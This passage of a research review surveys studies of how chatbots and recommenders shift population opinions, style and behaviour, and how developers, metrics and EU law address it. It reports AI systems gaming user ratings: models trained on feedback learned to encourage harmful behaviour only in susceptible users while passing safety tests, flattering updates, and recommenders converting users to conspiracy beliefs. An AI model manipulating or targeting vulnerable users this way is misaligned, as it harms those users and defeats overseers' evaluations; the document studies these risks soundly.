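Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no sign that the arguments that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures,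 although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

These correlations rest on few conditions, and the strategies differed much less in their effect on signing than on opinion, which makes any link harder to see. But the two effects also appeared in different people, with opinions changing mainly among those who had not supported the cause and signing increasing mainly among those who already did. In the American election experiment, chatbots similarly shifted candidate preference mostly among opponents and raised people's stated likelihood of voting mostly among supporters. So even a developer who could predict exactly how a model would change opinions would need separate data to predict what people would do.

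The effect on people's actions was regular enough to recur in two large samples and across most of the petitions. The evidence covers only small actions that people took right after a paid conversation, but a signature remains on a petition even if the signer later loses enthusiasm.

### Bias passed between people and AI

All these trials measure an effect in one direction. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from people to an AI and back to other people in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or happy. Exactly half of the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified groups as sad 65% of the time.

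The network amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If a network cannot find any pattern in its training labels, and 53% of them are "sad", it maximizes its accuracy by outputting "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training a network on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". The network always output "sad". When they instead used correct labels and switched 3% of them to create the same imbalance, the network's bias was only 3%.

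Another 50 people then judged new groups of faces, and saw the network's answer after giving their own. Before seeing the network's answers, they had said "sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 trials, their first answers moved towards the network's, reaching 61% "sad" in the last 50 trials. This shift did not appear when people passed their judgements to other people in the same way. Participants became less biased by the network if they believed its answers came from a person.

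An accurate AI had the opposite effect. Participants who worked with one in a task about moving dots made fewer errors in their own judgements. The experiments show that people learn from an AI's answers, and that this harms them only when the answers are wrong.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. They then showed people such pictures for 1.5 seconds each. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not change in this way.

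This is good evidence for each step in a feedback loop, but the researchers ran the loop only once. They did not train a new network on the answers of the people whom the first one had biased, or test whether the bias lasted beyond the session. The first participants had also lost most of their bias with practice, answering "sad" in 57% of the first quarter of the trials and 52% of the rest. The network learned from all of these answers, including early mistakes that people had since stopped making.

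### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that if such a loop keeps running, people and language models will reinforce each other's beliefs until the population becomes confident in a false belief that is hard to dislodge. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI each make repeated noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and try to estimate it. At each step, the AI combines its own evidence with people's beliefs, weighting their stated confidence by λ₁, and each person combines their own evidence with the AI's belief, weighting its stated confidence by λ₂. The AI's belief already includes theirs, but nobody accounts for this, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

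Each round trip through the AI multiplies confidence in old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is at most 1, everyone eventually finds the truth, but if it is above 1, they almost certainly never do. For example, with 100 people and both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21. After 20 round trips, confidence in the earliest evidence has grown about 45-fold, while a new measurement counts only once. The group therefore becomes increasingly certain of whatever its first few measurements happened to suggest.

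Whether lock-in occurs in a large population depends on how much weight the AI gives each person's beliefs as the number of people grows. If that weight stays fixed, even very low trust would seem to guarantee lock-in with a billion users. If the AI instead averages their beliefs, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge also work against lock-in.

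In the simulation, 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people who consulted an AI authority about contested questions. On all four questions, the group ended up near one extreme. Because language models played both the authority and the public, the result is weak evidence of how readily real people would defer.

The analysis of real conversations comes closest to observing a population. WildChat contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts from it and arranged them in a tree, with similar concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity depends on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. It is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They looked mainly at concepts related to morality,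 politics and religion.

Diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does not fit a simple convergence of people's ideas as they used chatbots. Qiu and colleagues then looked for a sudden change in the trend on the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other causes change gradually, so they should not shift the trend suddenly on those dates. At all three switches they could study, the trend in the main measure turned downwards, although the results for one switch were inconsistent on other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

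These findings suggest that a release can change what a population of users writes. They don't show that it changes what users believe, because people write in response to a model's replies, and a new version may prompt narrower questions from people whose views haven't changed. They also don't show that the loop is responsible, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human writing. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity drops.

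None of these studies establishes that a whole population, as opposed to individuals in trials, responds to a release in a lawlike way. Qiu and colleagues think that companies with their own chatbots are best placed to find out, because they can randomise releases. A company could release a new version in randomly chosen cities some months before the others, and survey residents of all the cities, including people who don't use the chatbot. Randomising by city instead of by user would also capture much of people's influence on one another.

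## Whether an average can stand for the population

A company that randomised a release by city would probably report the result as an average, such as a two-point shift in opinion. An average fully describes a population's state only if all populations with the same average would respond alike to the same release. Two rooms at 18 degrees can respond differently to the same heater if one has colder walls. Similarly, two populations with the same average opinion can respond differently to a release because of who listens to whom, how much people differ, or a few members who are unusually easy to influence.

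### Edits that lean one way

AI now often mediates what people say to each other. For more than two years, until it dropped the feature, LinkedIn offered a button that rewrote users' posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how such edits affect the opinion a text expresses. They asked nine language models from five families to improve posts, or turn arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then jointly scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

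Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts on all six topics in the improvement task. It made them less favourable to atheism and more favourable to the other five, including Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the bias may come from making posts more enthusiastic. The model families had largely similar biases, so a population divided among competing chatbots might still be pushed in one direction.

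These results exclude posts whose stance the edit reversed, since users would be unlikely to publish them. Reversals were also much more common in one direction. Gemma turned 61% of posts against feminism into posts in favour, and 0.4% of posts in favour into posts against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model, the figures were 19% and 1%. Some reversals happened because the model missed sarcasm, as when a post mocking alarm about melting ice became a sincere appeal for climate action. The classifiers misjudged about 18% of the human posts on feminism, but random mistakes would not be so one-sided.

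### An invisible neighbour

To find out what such edits could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of opinion change:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij f(x_j(t)).

Here x_i is person i's opinion, λ_i is their stubbornness (the weight they keep on their starting opinion), and W_ij is the share of their attention that goes to person j. The function f is the AI's edit. In the simplest version, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is the weight the edit keeps on the original opinion. This has the same effect as giving everyone an "invisible neighbor" who always holds opinion ν.

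Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 with a stubbornness of 0.2, and the AI has m = 0.9 and a neutral point of 0.8. One edit makes an opinion of 0.5 read as 0.53, a change of 0.03. People who read the edited posts move to 0.524. Their next posts express that new opinion, and the AI raises those too, so opinion rises to 0.541 and then 0.554. It settles at about 0.586, a shift of 0.086, which is nearly three times the effect of one edit.

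If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the final shift in the average is

(1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)) × the effect of one edit.

With a stubbornness of 0.5, the shift is about 0.027, less than a single edit produces. For this AI, the network amplifies the bias only if stubbornness is below about 0.47. Amplification therefore depends on the people as well as the AI, and nobody could predict it by testing the AI's edits alone.

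The formula has no term for the network because, under these assumptions, who follows whom doesn't affect the average. It does once people differ in stubbornness. Suppose half the population has a stubbornness of 0.2 and half 0.8, for an average of 0.5. If everyone pays equal attention to everyone else, average opinion shifts by 0.027, the same as if everyone had a stubbornness of 0.5. If the two halves never talk to each other, the first shifts by 0.086 and the second by 0.007. The overall average then shifts by 0.047, which is 70% more, even though the people and the AI are the same.

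A single person can matter even more. Suppose people with a stubbornness of 0.2 and an average starting opinion of 0.5 all follow one influencer, who never changes her mind. If her opinion is 0.1, the AI makes her posts read as 0.17, and her followers end up at an average of 0.236 instead of 0.18. If her opinion is 0.9, the AI makes her posts read as 0.89, and her followers end up at 0.812 instead of 0.82. The same AI raises the followers' average opinion in the first case and lowers it in the second, even though they start from the same average.

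Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users, with edits modelled on Gemma's. When 60% of simulated users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of one round of edits. A high ratio doesn't mean that opinions moved very far, because the effect of one round may be small. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the minority.

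In the Twitter and Google Plus networks, where people can follow someone who doesn't follow them back, some individuals' opinions never settled even though the average did. Someone who watched only the average would have thought everyone's opinion had settled.

Experiments with people support the original opinion model, but nobody has tested the version with AI edits on a real platform. That version also assumes that the AI's bias never changes.

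### Grok's explanations of posts

A platform can change that bias by editing a sentence in its instructions to the model. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the chatbot Grok adds context to a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. They ran it five times on each post and got three claims per run. Another language model then classified the 1,170 claims.

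An average over all the posts would show that Grok often agrees with what it explains, but would hide a difference between pro-choice and pro-life posts. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After adjustment for repeated measurements of the same posts, Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38 points).

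X's instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and the researchers removed them one at a time. The guideline to provide truthful insights, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", had the largest effect. Without it, the difference between the two kinds of post was no longer statistically significant.

The audit covered only one topic and posts from 2016, and it measured Grok's claims rather than readers' opinions. But it shows that one sentence can change how a system treats two groups of users. A model of the population that assumed the AI's bias was fixed would be out of date as soon as the platform edited the AI's instructions.

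### The same average with a different spread

An average can also stay the same while people become more alike. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, this depends on whether the chatbot is shared and fixed, shared and retrained on users' writing, or personalised. Each writer moves towards (1 − c)r_i + cq, a mixture of their preferred style r_i and the chatbot's style q, where c is how much they conform.

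For example, two writers, Ana and Ben, might differ in how often they use contractions such as "don't". Without a chatbot, Ana would use one in 20% of the places where she could, and Ben in 60%. Both conform halfway to their chatbot, so c = 0.5. The fixed chatbot uses contractions 80% of the time. Each personalised chatbot takes two-thirds of its new data from its own user and the rest from the average of both users.

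| Chatbot | Ana | Ben | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40 points |
| Shared and fixed | 50% | 70% | 60% | 20 points |
| Shared and retrained | 30% | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| Personalised | 25% | 55% | 40% | 30 points |

A researcher who tracked only the average would detect the fixed chatbot but not the other two, because the average with either of them is the same as with no chatbot. Yet the retrained chatbot halves the difference between the writers. A researcher who tracked only that difference could not tell the fixed chatbot from the retrained one.

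These patterns hold for any number of writers if they all conform equally. Otherwise, even the average depends on who conforms. Suppose Ana ignores the retrained chatbot while Ben still conforms halfway. The chatbot's style then settles at 33%, below the writers' average preference of 40%, because Ana's writing keeps pulling it towards her preference and Ben's writing follows. People who resist a shared chatbot can therefore influence it more than people who conform to it.

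In simulations with 100 writers and ten features of style, diversity on the paper's scale fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 when the chatbots learned only from the population as a whole, and to 0.171 when each learned only from its own user. The parameters were invented, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not forecast how much variety real writing will lose.

The paper also models why people would conform. Each writer gains b from using a style that readers find clear, loses a by giving up their own style, and gains d from standing out. If writers depart from the chatbot's style in unrelated ways and b is more than twice d, each will choose to conform by (b − d)/(b − d + a). The best level for the group is lower, at (b − 2d)/(b − 2d + a), because each writer who conforms also makes the others less distinctive. With b = 3 and a = d = 1, writers conform by two-thirds when one-half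 would be better for the group. Each writer has chosen what is best for themselves, so a developer who checked only whether the chatbot helped each user would miss the loss. The result can reverse if two writers share the same quirks, since one may stand out more when the other conforms.

Some evidence from real people suggests that an average can rise while variety falls. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, cite controlled studies in which generative AI made individuals' work better or more novel but made different people's work more similar. They think this convergence is not inevitable and depends on how few companies provide the models, how similar the models' outputs are, how much the models personalise, how varied people's prompts are, and how often people act on the advice.

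### Groups played by AI models

Some researchers have used language models to simulate the people in a group, so they can easily vary who is in it. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. A neutral AI adviser had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups. An adviser that agreed or disagreed with people had more influence when it knew their profiles. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that groups of identical AI agents reached agreement faster and more predictably than groups of different ones.

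These findings suggest that an average is a better guide to uniform groups than to mixed ones, but they are weak evidence about people because simulated opinions can depend on the language model used. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) placed AI agents in networks where half strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed. Agents based on Llama drifted towards agreement in most of the networks, while agents based on Gemma barely moved in 100 rounds in any network. If the choice of language model determines whether opinions change at all, the simulation is measuring the language models. Grisold and Schneider used three models to reduce this problem, and they present their results as hypotheses for later studies.

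### A susceptible minority

Averages are least informative when a system treats a few people differently from everyone else. In their 2024 experiments on training with simulated user feedback, Williams and colleagues first assumed that every user would reward harmful encouragement. To make the therapy conversations more realistic, they then had only some users reward it, while the rest rewarded good advice. Short descriptions of the users implied that the first group was gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the second was independent.

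Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and still advised the others properly. It also did this when the users' descriptions didn't say who was gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups. A model that encouraged harmful behaviour in everyone would please 2% of users and annoy the rest, but one that can tell the groups apart gets good ratings from both.

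The average rating can make such a change look like an improvement. Suppose 70% of ordinary users are satisfied before and after training, while satisfaction among the susceptible 2% rises from 50% to 95% because the chatbot now encourages their drug use. Overall satisfaction rises from 69.6% to 70.5%. A developer running an A/B test would see a small gain and might launch the new version.

Standard safety tests did not reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were the same after training as before. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the therapy models' scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place.

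The model could target people only because it had information about them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a great deal about themselves, and memory features store what they reveal.

Language models played the users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people are susceptible. It is better evidence of what training can do if some are. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour after training larger models (up to 27 billion parameters), but they did not design that check to study small minorities.

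Later work supports parts of this picture. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for harmful output, though one case doesn't show how common such feedback is. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a different fault in that it flattered users in general. When Han and colleagues trained on hearts, the resulting goodbyes were also widespread enough to show up in overall counts.

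*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in commercial use, found that the balance of positive and negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict ratings from the type of use, without measuring the quality of the reply. The developers did not train the chatbot directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

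The susceptible group may also be larger than 2%, at least for milder influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) notes that people tend to prefer flattering chatbots to ones that push back. In its experiment, people asked an AI for advice on personal conflicts, and some saw a banner warning that the AI was sycophantic. The warnings changed how people saw the AI and made them less dependent on it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence.

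People also react to flattery in different ways. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes users who stopped chatting with the AI and used it only for practical tasks, and quotes a user who wrote that people begin to accept the flattery "out of loneliness". If the users who stopped chatting also stop giving ratings, more of the remaining feedback will come from people who accept the flattery.

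None of these studies shows that a deployed chatbot has learned to single out susceptible people. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how flattery might lead someone to share private worries that a chatbot could then exploit, but presents this as a mechanism researchers still have to test.

### When one number is enough

An average is adequate when everyone receives the same treatment, responds to it in the same proportion and has equal influence on others. The Lock-in Hypothesis makes a similar simplification by giving everyone in its mathematical model the same trust in the AI. A total is also enough for some purposes, as it was for the electricity company trying to cut peak demand.

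People's behavior often doesn't change in proportion to their trust in an AI system, so two populations with the same average trust can behave differently. Suppose people follow a chatbot's medical advice without checking it if and only if their trust exceeds 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone's trust is 0.5, nobody follows the advice unchecked. If half the population has a trust of 0 and the other half has a trust of 1, the average is still 0.5, but half the population follows it unchecked.

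Dividing the population into subgroups solves this problem if people within each group are similar and the researcher knows which differences matter. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno report that reliance on AI varies with age, education, profession and culture, so these are sensible traits to group by first. For opinions, people's initial views matter too, since the election chatbots changed preferences mainly among opponents. The researcher must also measure how much the groups listen to one another, because two groups that never talk can shift by a different amount than the same people mixed together.

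Comparing subgroups is not enough when the system responds to individuals. A developer who compared users by age and country could miss that a chatbot had learned in training to treat people differently if they mentioned being lonely, because the developer never thought to define those users as a group. Individual records are also necessary when one person has a very large following, or when small benefits to many users cannot offset a serious harm to one. Formal interaction models can represent individuals, but someone has to decide which facts about each person to include. Williams and colleagues recommend looking closely at conversations from training, since a test built from other conversations may not contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

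## What each view implies for influence and control

How much a system controls its users is a separate question from how much its developer, its users or the state control the system. A developer can completely control a chatbot and still not know how it affects people. If the developer did know which users the chatbot made more dependent, it could use that information to protect them or to keep them coming back.

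### What a controller needs

Influencing something only requires having an effect on it. An open window influences a room's temperature but doesn't control it, because control also requires a way to change the temperature, a way to measure it, a model of how it responds, and a target. A thermostat has a switch for the heater, a thermometer, a built-in rule that heating makes the room warmer, and a setting such as 20 degrees.

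By this standard, a frozen chatbot influences its user population but does not control it, because it has no measurement of the population. Its developer has more of what it needs:

- *Lever.* The developer can change the reward, the weights, the system prompt or the memory feature, sometimes for everyone within days.
- *Measurement.* It has detailed records of ratings, return visits and messages. It knows much less about what users believe, what they do elsewhere, or how they affect people who don't use the product.
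- *Model of the response.* A/B tests help predict short-term use, and Meta's reward model predicted changes in hearts. Nobody has published a model that reliably predicts how a chatbot release will change a population's opinions over several months.
- *Target.* Companies set targets for usage, such as OpenAI's goal of 5% more daily users. There is no agreed target for what users should come to believe or want, and many people would object to a company having one.

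A developer is much closer to controlling how often people use a chatbot than to controlling their opinions, although it may influence both. Users can complain, leave or organise, but they rarely see more than their own conversations. A state can order changes and impose fines, but it depends on companies and outside researchers for measurements.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can change what people do:

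P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of users, and F is the set of changes the firm could make to its system. z(u) is user u's behaviour under the present system, z_f(u) is their behaviour after change f, and dist is the distance between these behaviours. The formula averages this distance over all users for each possible change, and performative power is the largest of these averages.

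Suppose a chatbot has five users, and its developer could either make its tone warmer or send daily reminders. The table gives each user's minutes of use per day.

| User | Now | Warmer tone | Distance | Reminders | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 35 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 5 |
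| Average | 30 | 30 | 8 | 35 | 5 |

The developer's performative power is 8 minutes, because the warmer tone has the larger average distance. Average use stays at 30 minutes under the warmer tone, so someone who tracked only that average would conclude the tone had no effect. The formula averages the size of each person's change, so increases and decreases don't cancel out.

The result depends on which changes and outcomes the investigator includes. If shutting down the service counted as a possible change, performative power would be 30 minutes. If z recorded opinions instead of minutes, the reminders might matter more than the tone. Measuring the effect of one change gives only a lower bound on performative power, since the firm may have other options with larger effects.

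Hardt and colleagues prove that the less performative power a firm has, the less it can gain by steering people instead of fitting a model to their existing behavior. In their model of strategic classification, a monopolist has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person, because it can then push everyone as far as they are willing to go. Memory features might increase a chatbot developer's power in a similar way.

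### Moving the top search result

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension to measure this power from outside a company. The extension rearranged search results on Google and Bing. Each time one of the 85 participants searched, it applied a randomly chosen arrangement before the page appeared. This took about 40 milliseconds, and people in an early test gave no sign of noticing. Over five months the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

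Google's top result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell by 19 percentage points to 24%, a 44% drop. Swapping it with the third result lowered its share by 27 points. On the 3% of searches that brought up a shopping box, advertisements, boxes and a drop of one place together cut its clicks by 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone could therefore conclude that any of several orders was the best. Google's own order still seemed better than the alternatives, because its first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did when they were moved there.

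If z records whether a user clicks on Google's first choice, Google's performative power over these participants was at least 0.27. The researchers recruited the participants personally or by email, so the figure may differ for the wider public. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK when a result dropped two places. The researchers also assumed that one rearranged search doesn't affect the next, so the experiment can't show whether months of rearranged results would change what people search for or believe.

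### From power to competition law

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring Google's comparison shopping service in search results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Competition authorities traditionally define a market and then estimate a firm's share of it or its power to raise prices. This is difficult when a service is free and connects several groups. An investigator can measure performative power without defining the market.

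Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a rival shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google. Of those visitors, 70% come while the site is one of the top two results. They take the 66% loss for the top result, assume that the average loss is a fifth smaller, and get 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

A high measure of performative power is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing. Hardt and colleagues point out that inferring harm from power takes further argument. For example, a navigation app that keeps drivers away from a flooded road also has a lot of performative power.

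### Predicting shifts before a launch

To decide whether a change in users is harmful, a developer has to know how they would change and have something to compare the change with. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a method that a developer could apply before launching a recommender:

1. Train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose, so that it can infer their changing preferences.
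2. Use this model to simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", which are changes the developer has some reason to trust, and penalise the recommender for departing from them.

A safe shift in people's preferences can be roughly defined as either no change from their initial preferences or the "natural" change that would occur if recommendations were random.

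For example, suppose a listener values jazz at 5 and pop at 1. Weeks of pop recommendations would raise her value for pop to 8, while jazz recommendations would not change her tastes. With random recommendations, she would come to value jazz at 4 and pop at 2, which are her natural preferences. A recommender trained only on engagement would recommend pop, because 8 is more than 5. If the recommender instead weighted her current, initial and natural preferences equally, pop would score 8 + 1 + 2 = 11 and jazz would score 5 + 5 + 4 = 14, so it would recommend jazz.

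The researchers tested the method on simulated users. The table shows how well the recommended items scored under each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

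Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove users' preferences into a narrow range where their choices were more predictable. The penalty kept preferences much closer to the safe shifts but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

These figures come from a version of the test in which the researchers knew the users' true preferences, which a real developer would have to estimate. When the researchers estimated them too, their model gave one unpenalised recommender a combined score of 7.17, although its true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, so it was more reliable for comparing the two than for measuring how bad either was. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating users.

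The method would be harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no obvious equivalent of random recommendations. It also requires assuming how preferences lead to choices. Because it penalises every departure from a safe shift, it could penalise a tutoring program that taught students to enjoy algebra as much as one that made them dependent on the program.

### Longer tests and slower releases

Many of the failures described earlier began with quick ratings, so an obvious remedy is to judge a system by how people respond over months. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why this can help or backfire. It can help by revealing delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but erodes trust, which is one reason YouTube explored training its recommender over longer periods.

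But planning further ahead can also make it worthwhile for a system to change people. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. It loses 100 points the first time because Bob dislikes such content, but the experience turns him into a believer, and the system earns 100 points each time after that. The system gains from converting Bob only if it counts at least three rounds. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change in preferences. Causing the change is the best policy over a long enough period if the changed person yields a higher average reward.

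A developer could reduce this problem by using long-term measures to block bad releases rather than to pick the highest-scoring one. This would weaken the incentive but not remove it, since a version could still pass by making its users easier to please. Context swapping could weaken the incentive further.

Suppose a randomly chosen held-out group stays on the old version of the system while everyone else gets the new one. If, after six months, 30% of people on the new version follow its medical advice without checking it, compared with 25% of the held-out group, the new version has probably added about five percentage points. This comparison misses any effects that both versions have on people. It also misses effects that spread from one group to the other, though randomising by city would partly capture those.

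Slower updates give a population time to settle before the developer measures it. In the language app whose users adjusted gradually, a measurement after one round captured only half the effect. But moving slowly is a disadvantage when an update goes wrong, as in April 2025, when OpenAI needed to withdraw its update within days. A developer that releases new versions slowly can still be ready to restore an old one within days.

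In a staged release, a small share of people get the new version first. This limits the damage if the version is bad, but it can make the effect look smaller than it will be once everyone has it. In the earlier example of a phrase that people also pick up from one another, its use among the chatbot's users rises by 4.06 per 10,000 words when 1% of people have the chatbot, and by 10 when everyone does. The developer could detect this growth by comparing each stage with a place that doesn't have the chatbot.

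### Old preferences or new ones

All these tools need a target, which is hard to define when a system changes what people want. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, although the prospect of this change might have horrified her at the start.

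They model such cases as a Markov decision process whose reward function, R_θ, can change. Here θ is a person's state of mind, including their preferences and beliefs, which the system's actions can alter. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because at first he wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them, but once he believes them he always wants to see them. The model doesn't determine whether his earlier or later preferences should take priority. If the system were introducing him to exercise instead, its influence might seem welcome even with the same numbers.

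Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a problem with each.

| Target | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any objection they had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the person miserable |
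| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Still allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
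| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | May allow only doing nothing |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the problem with initial preferences. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he was.

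The last target in the table allows a policy π only if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ, where EU_θ is expected reward evaluated under θ and π₀ is doing nothing. It then picks a policy that no other allowed policy improves on. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. The rule would be stricter for a whole population, because a policy would have to score at least as well as doing nothing under every state of mind that any user might reach.

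The 2022 penalty combines real-time, initial and natural-shifts rewards. Combining them hedges between imperfect targets, so good results in simulation don't show that the combination is the right target.

The same difficulty arises with the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, some of whom had grown attached to it by using it. A company could justify any product that created enough attachment if it counted only their new preferences, but ignoring those preferences would mean dismissing people for having changed. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count. A developer could at least look for conflicts between users' earlier and later preferences and have people decide how to handle them, rather than leaving that to training.

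### What EU law requires

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' mental well-being. It must also undergo yearly outside audits and give vetted researchers access to data, and it can be fined up to 6% of worldwide revenue for violations, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

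Access to data could give states and researchers some of the measurements they lack, such as what a system showed people before they made a choice. But it is unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly EU users for the search function, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat, although the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system" of the search engine.

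The EU's AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Its ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since August 2026, companies have had to tell users when they are dealing with an AI. However, the experiment with sycophancy warnings suggests that telling people about an influence may not protect them from it. The European AI Office now alone supervises AI built into very large platforms and search engines, and it can demand information and carry out inspections, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

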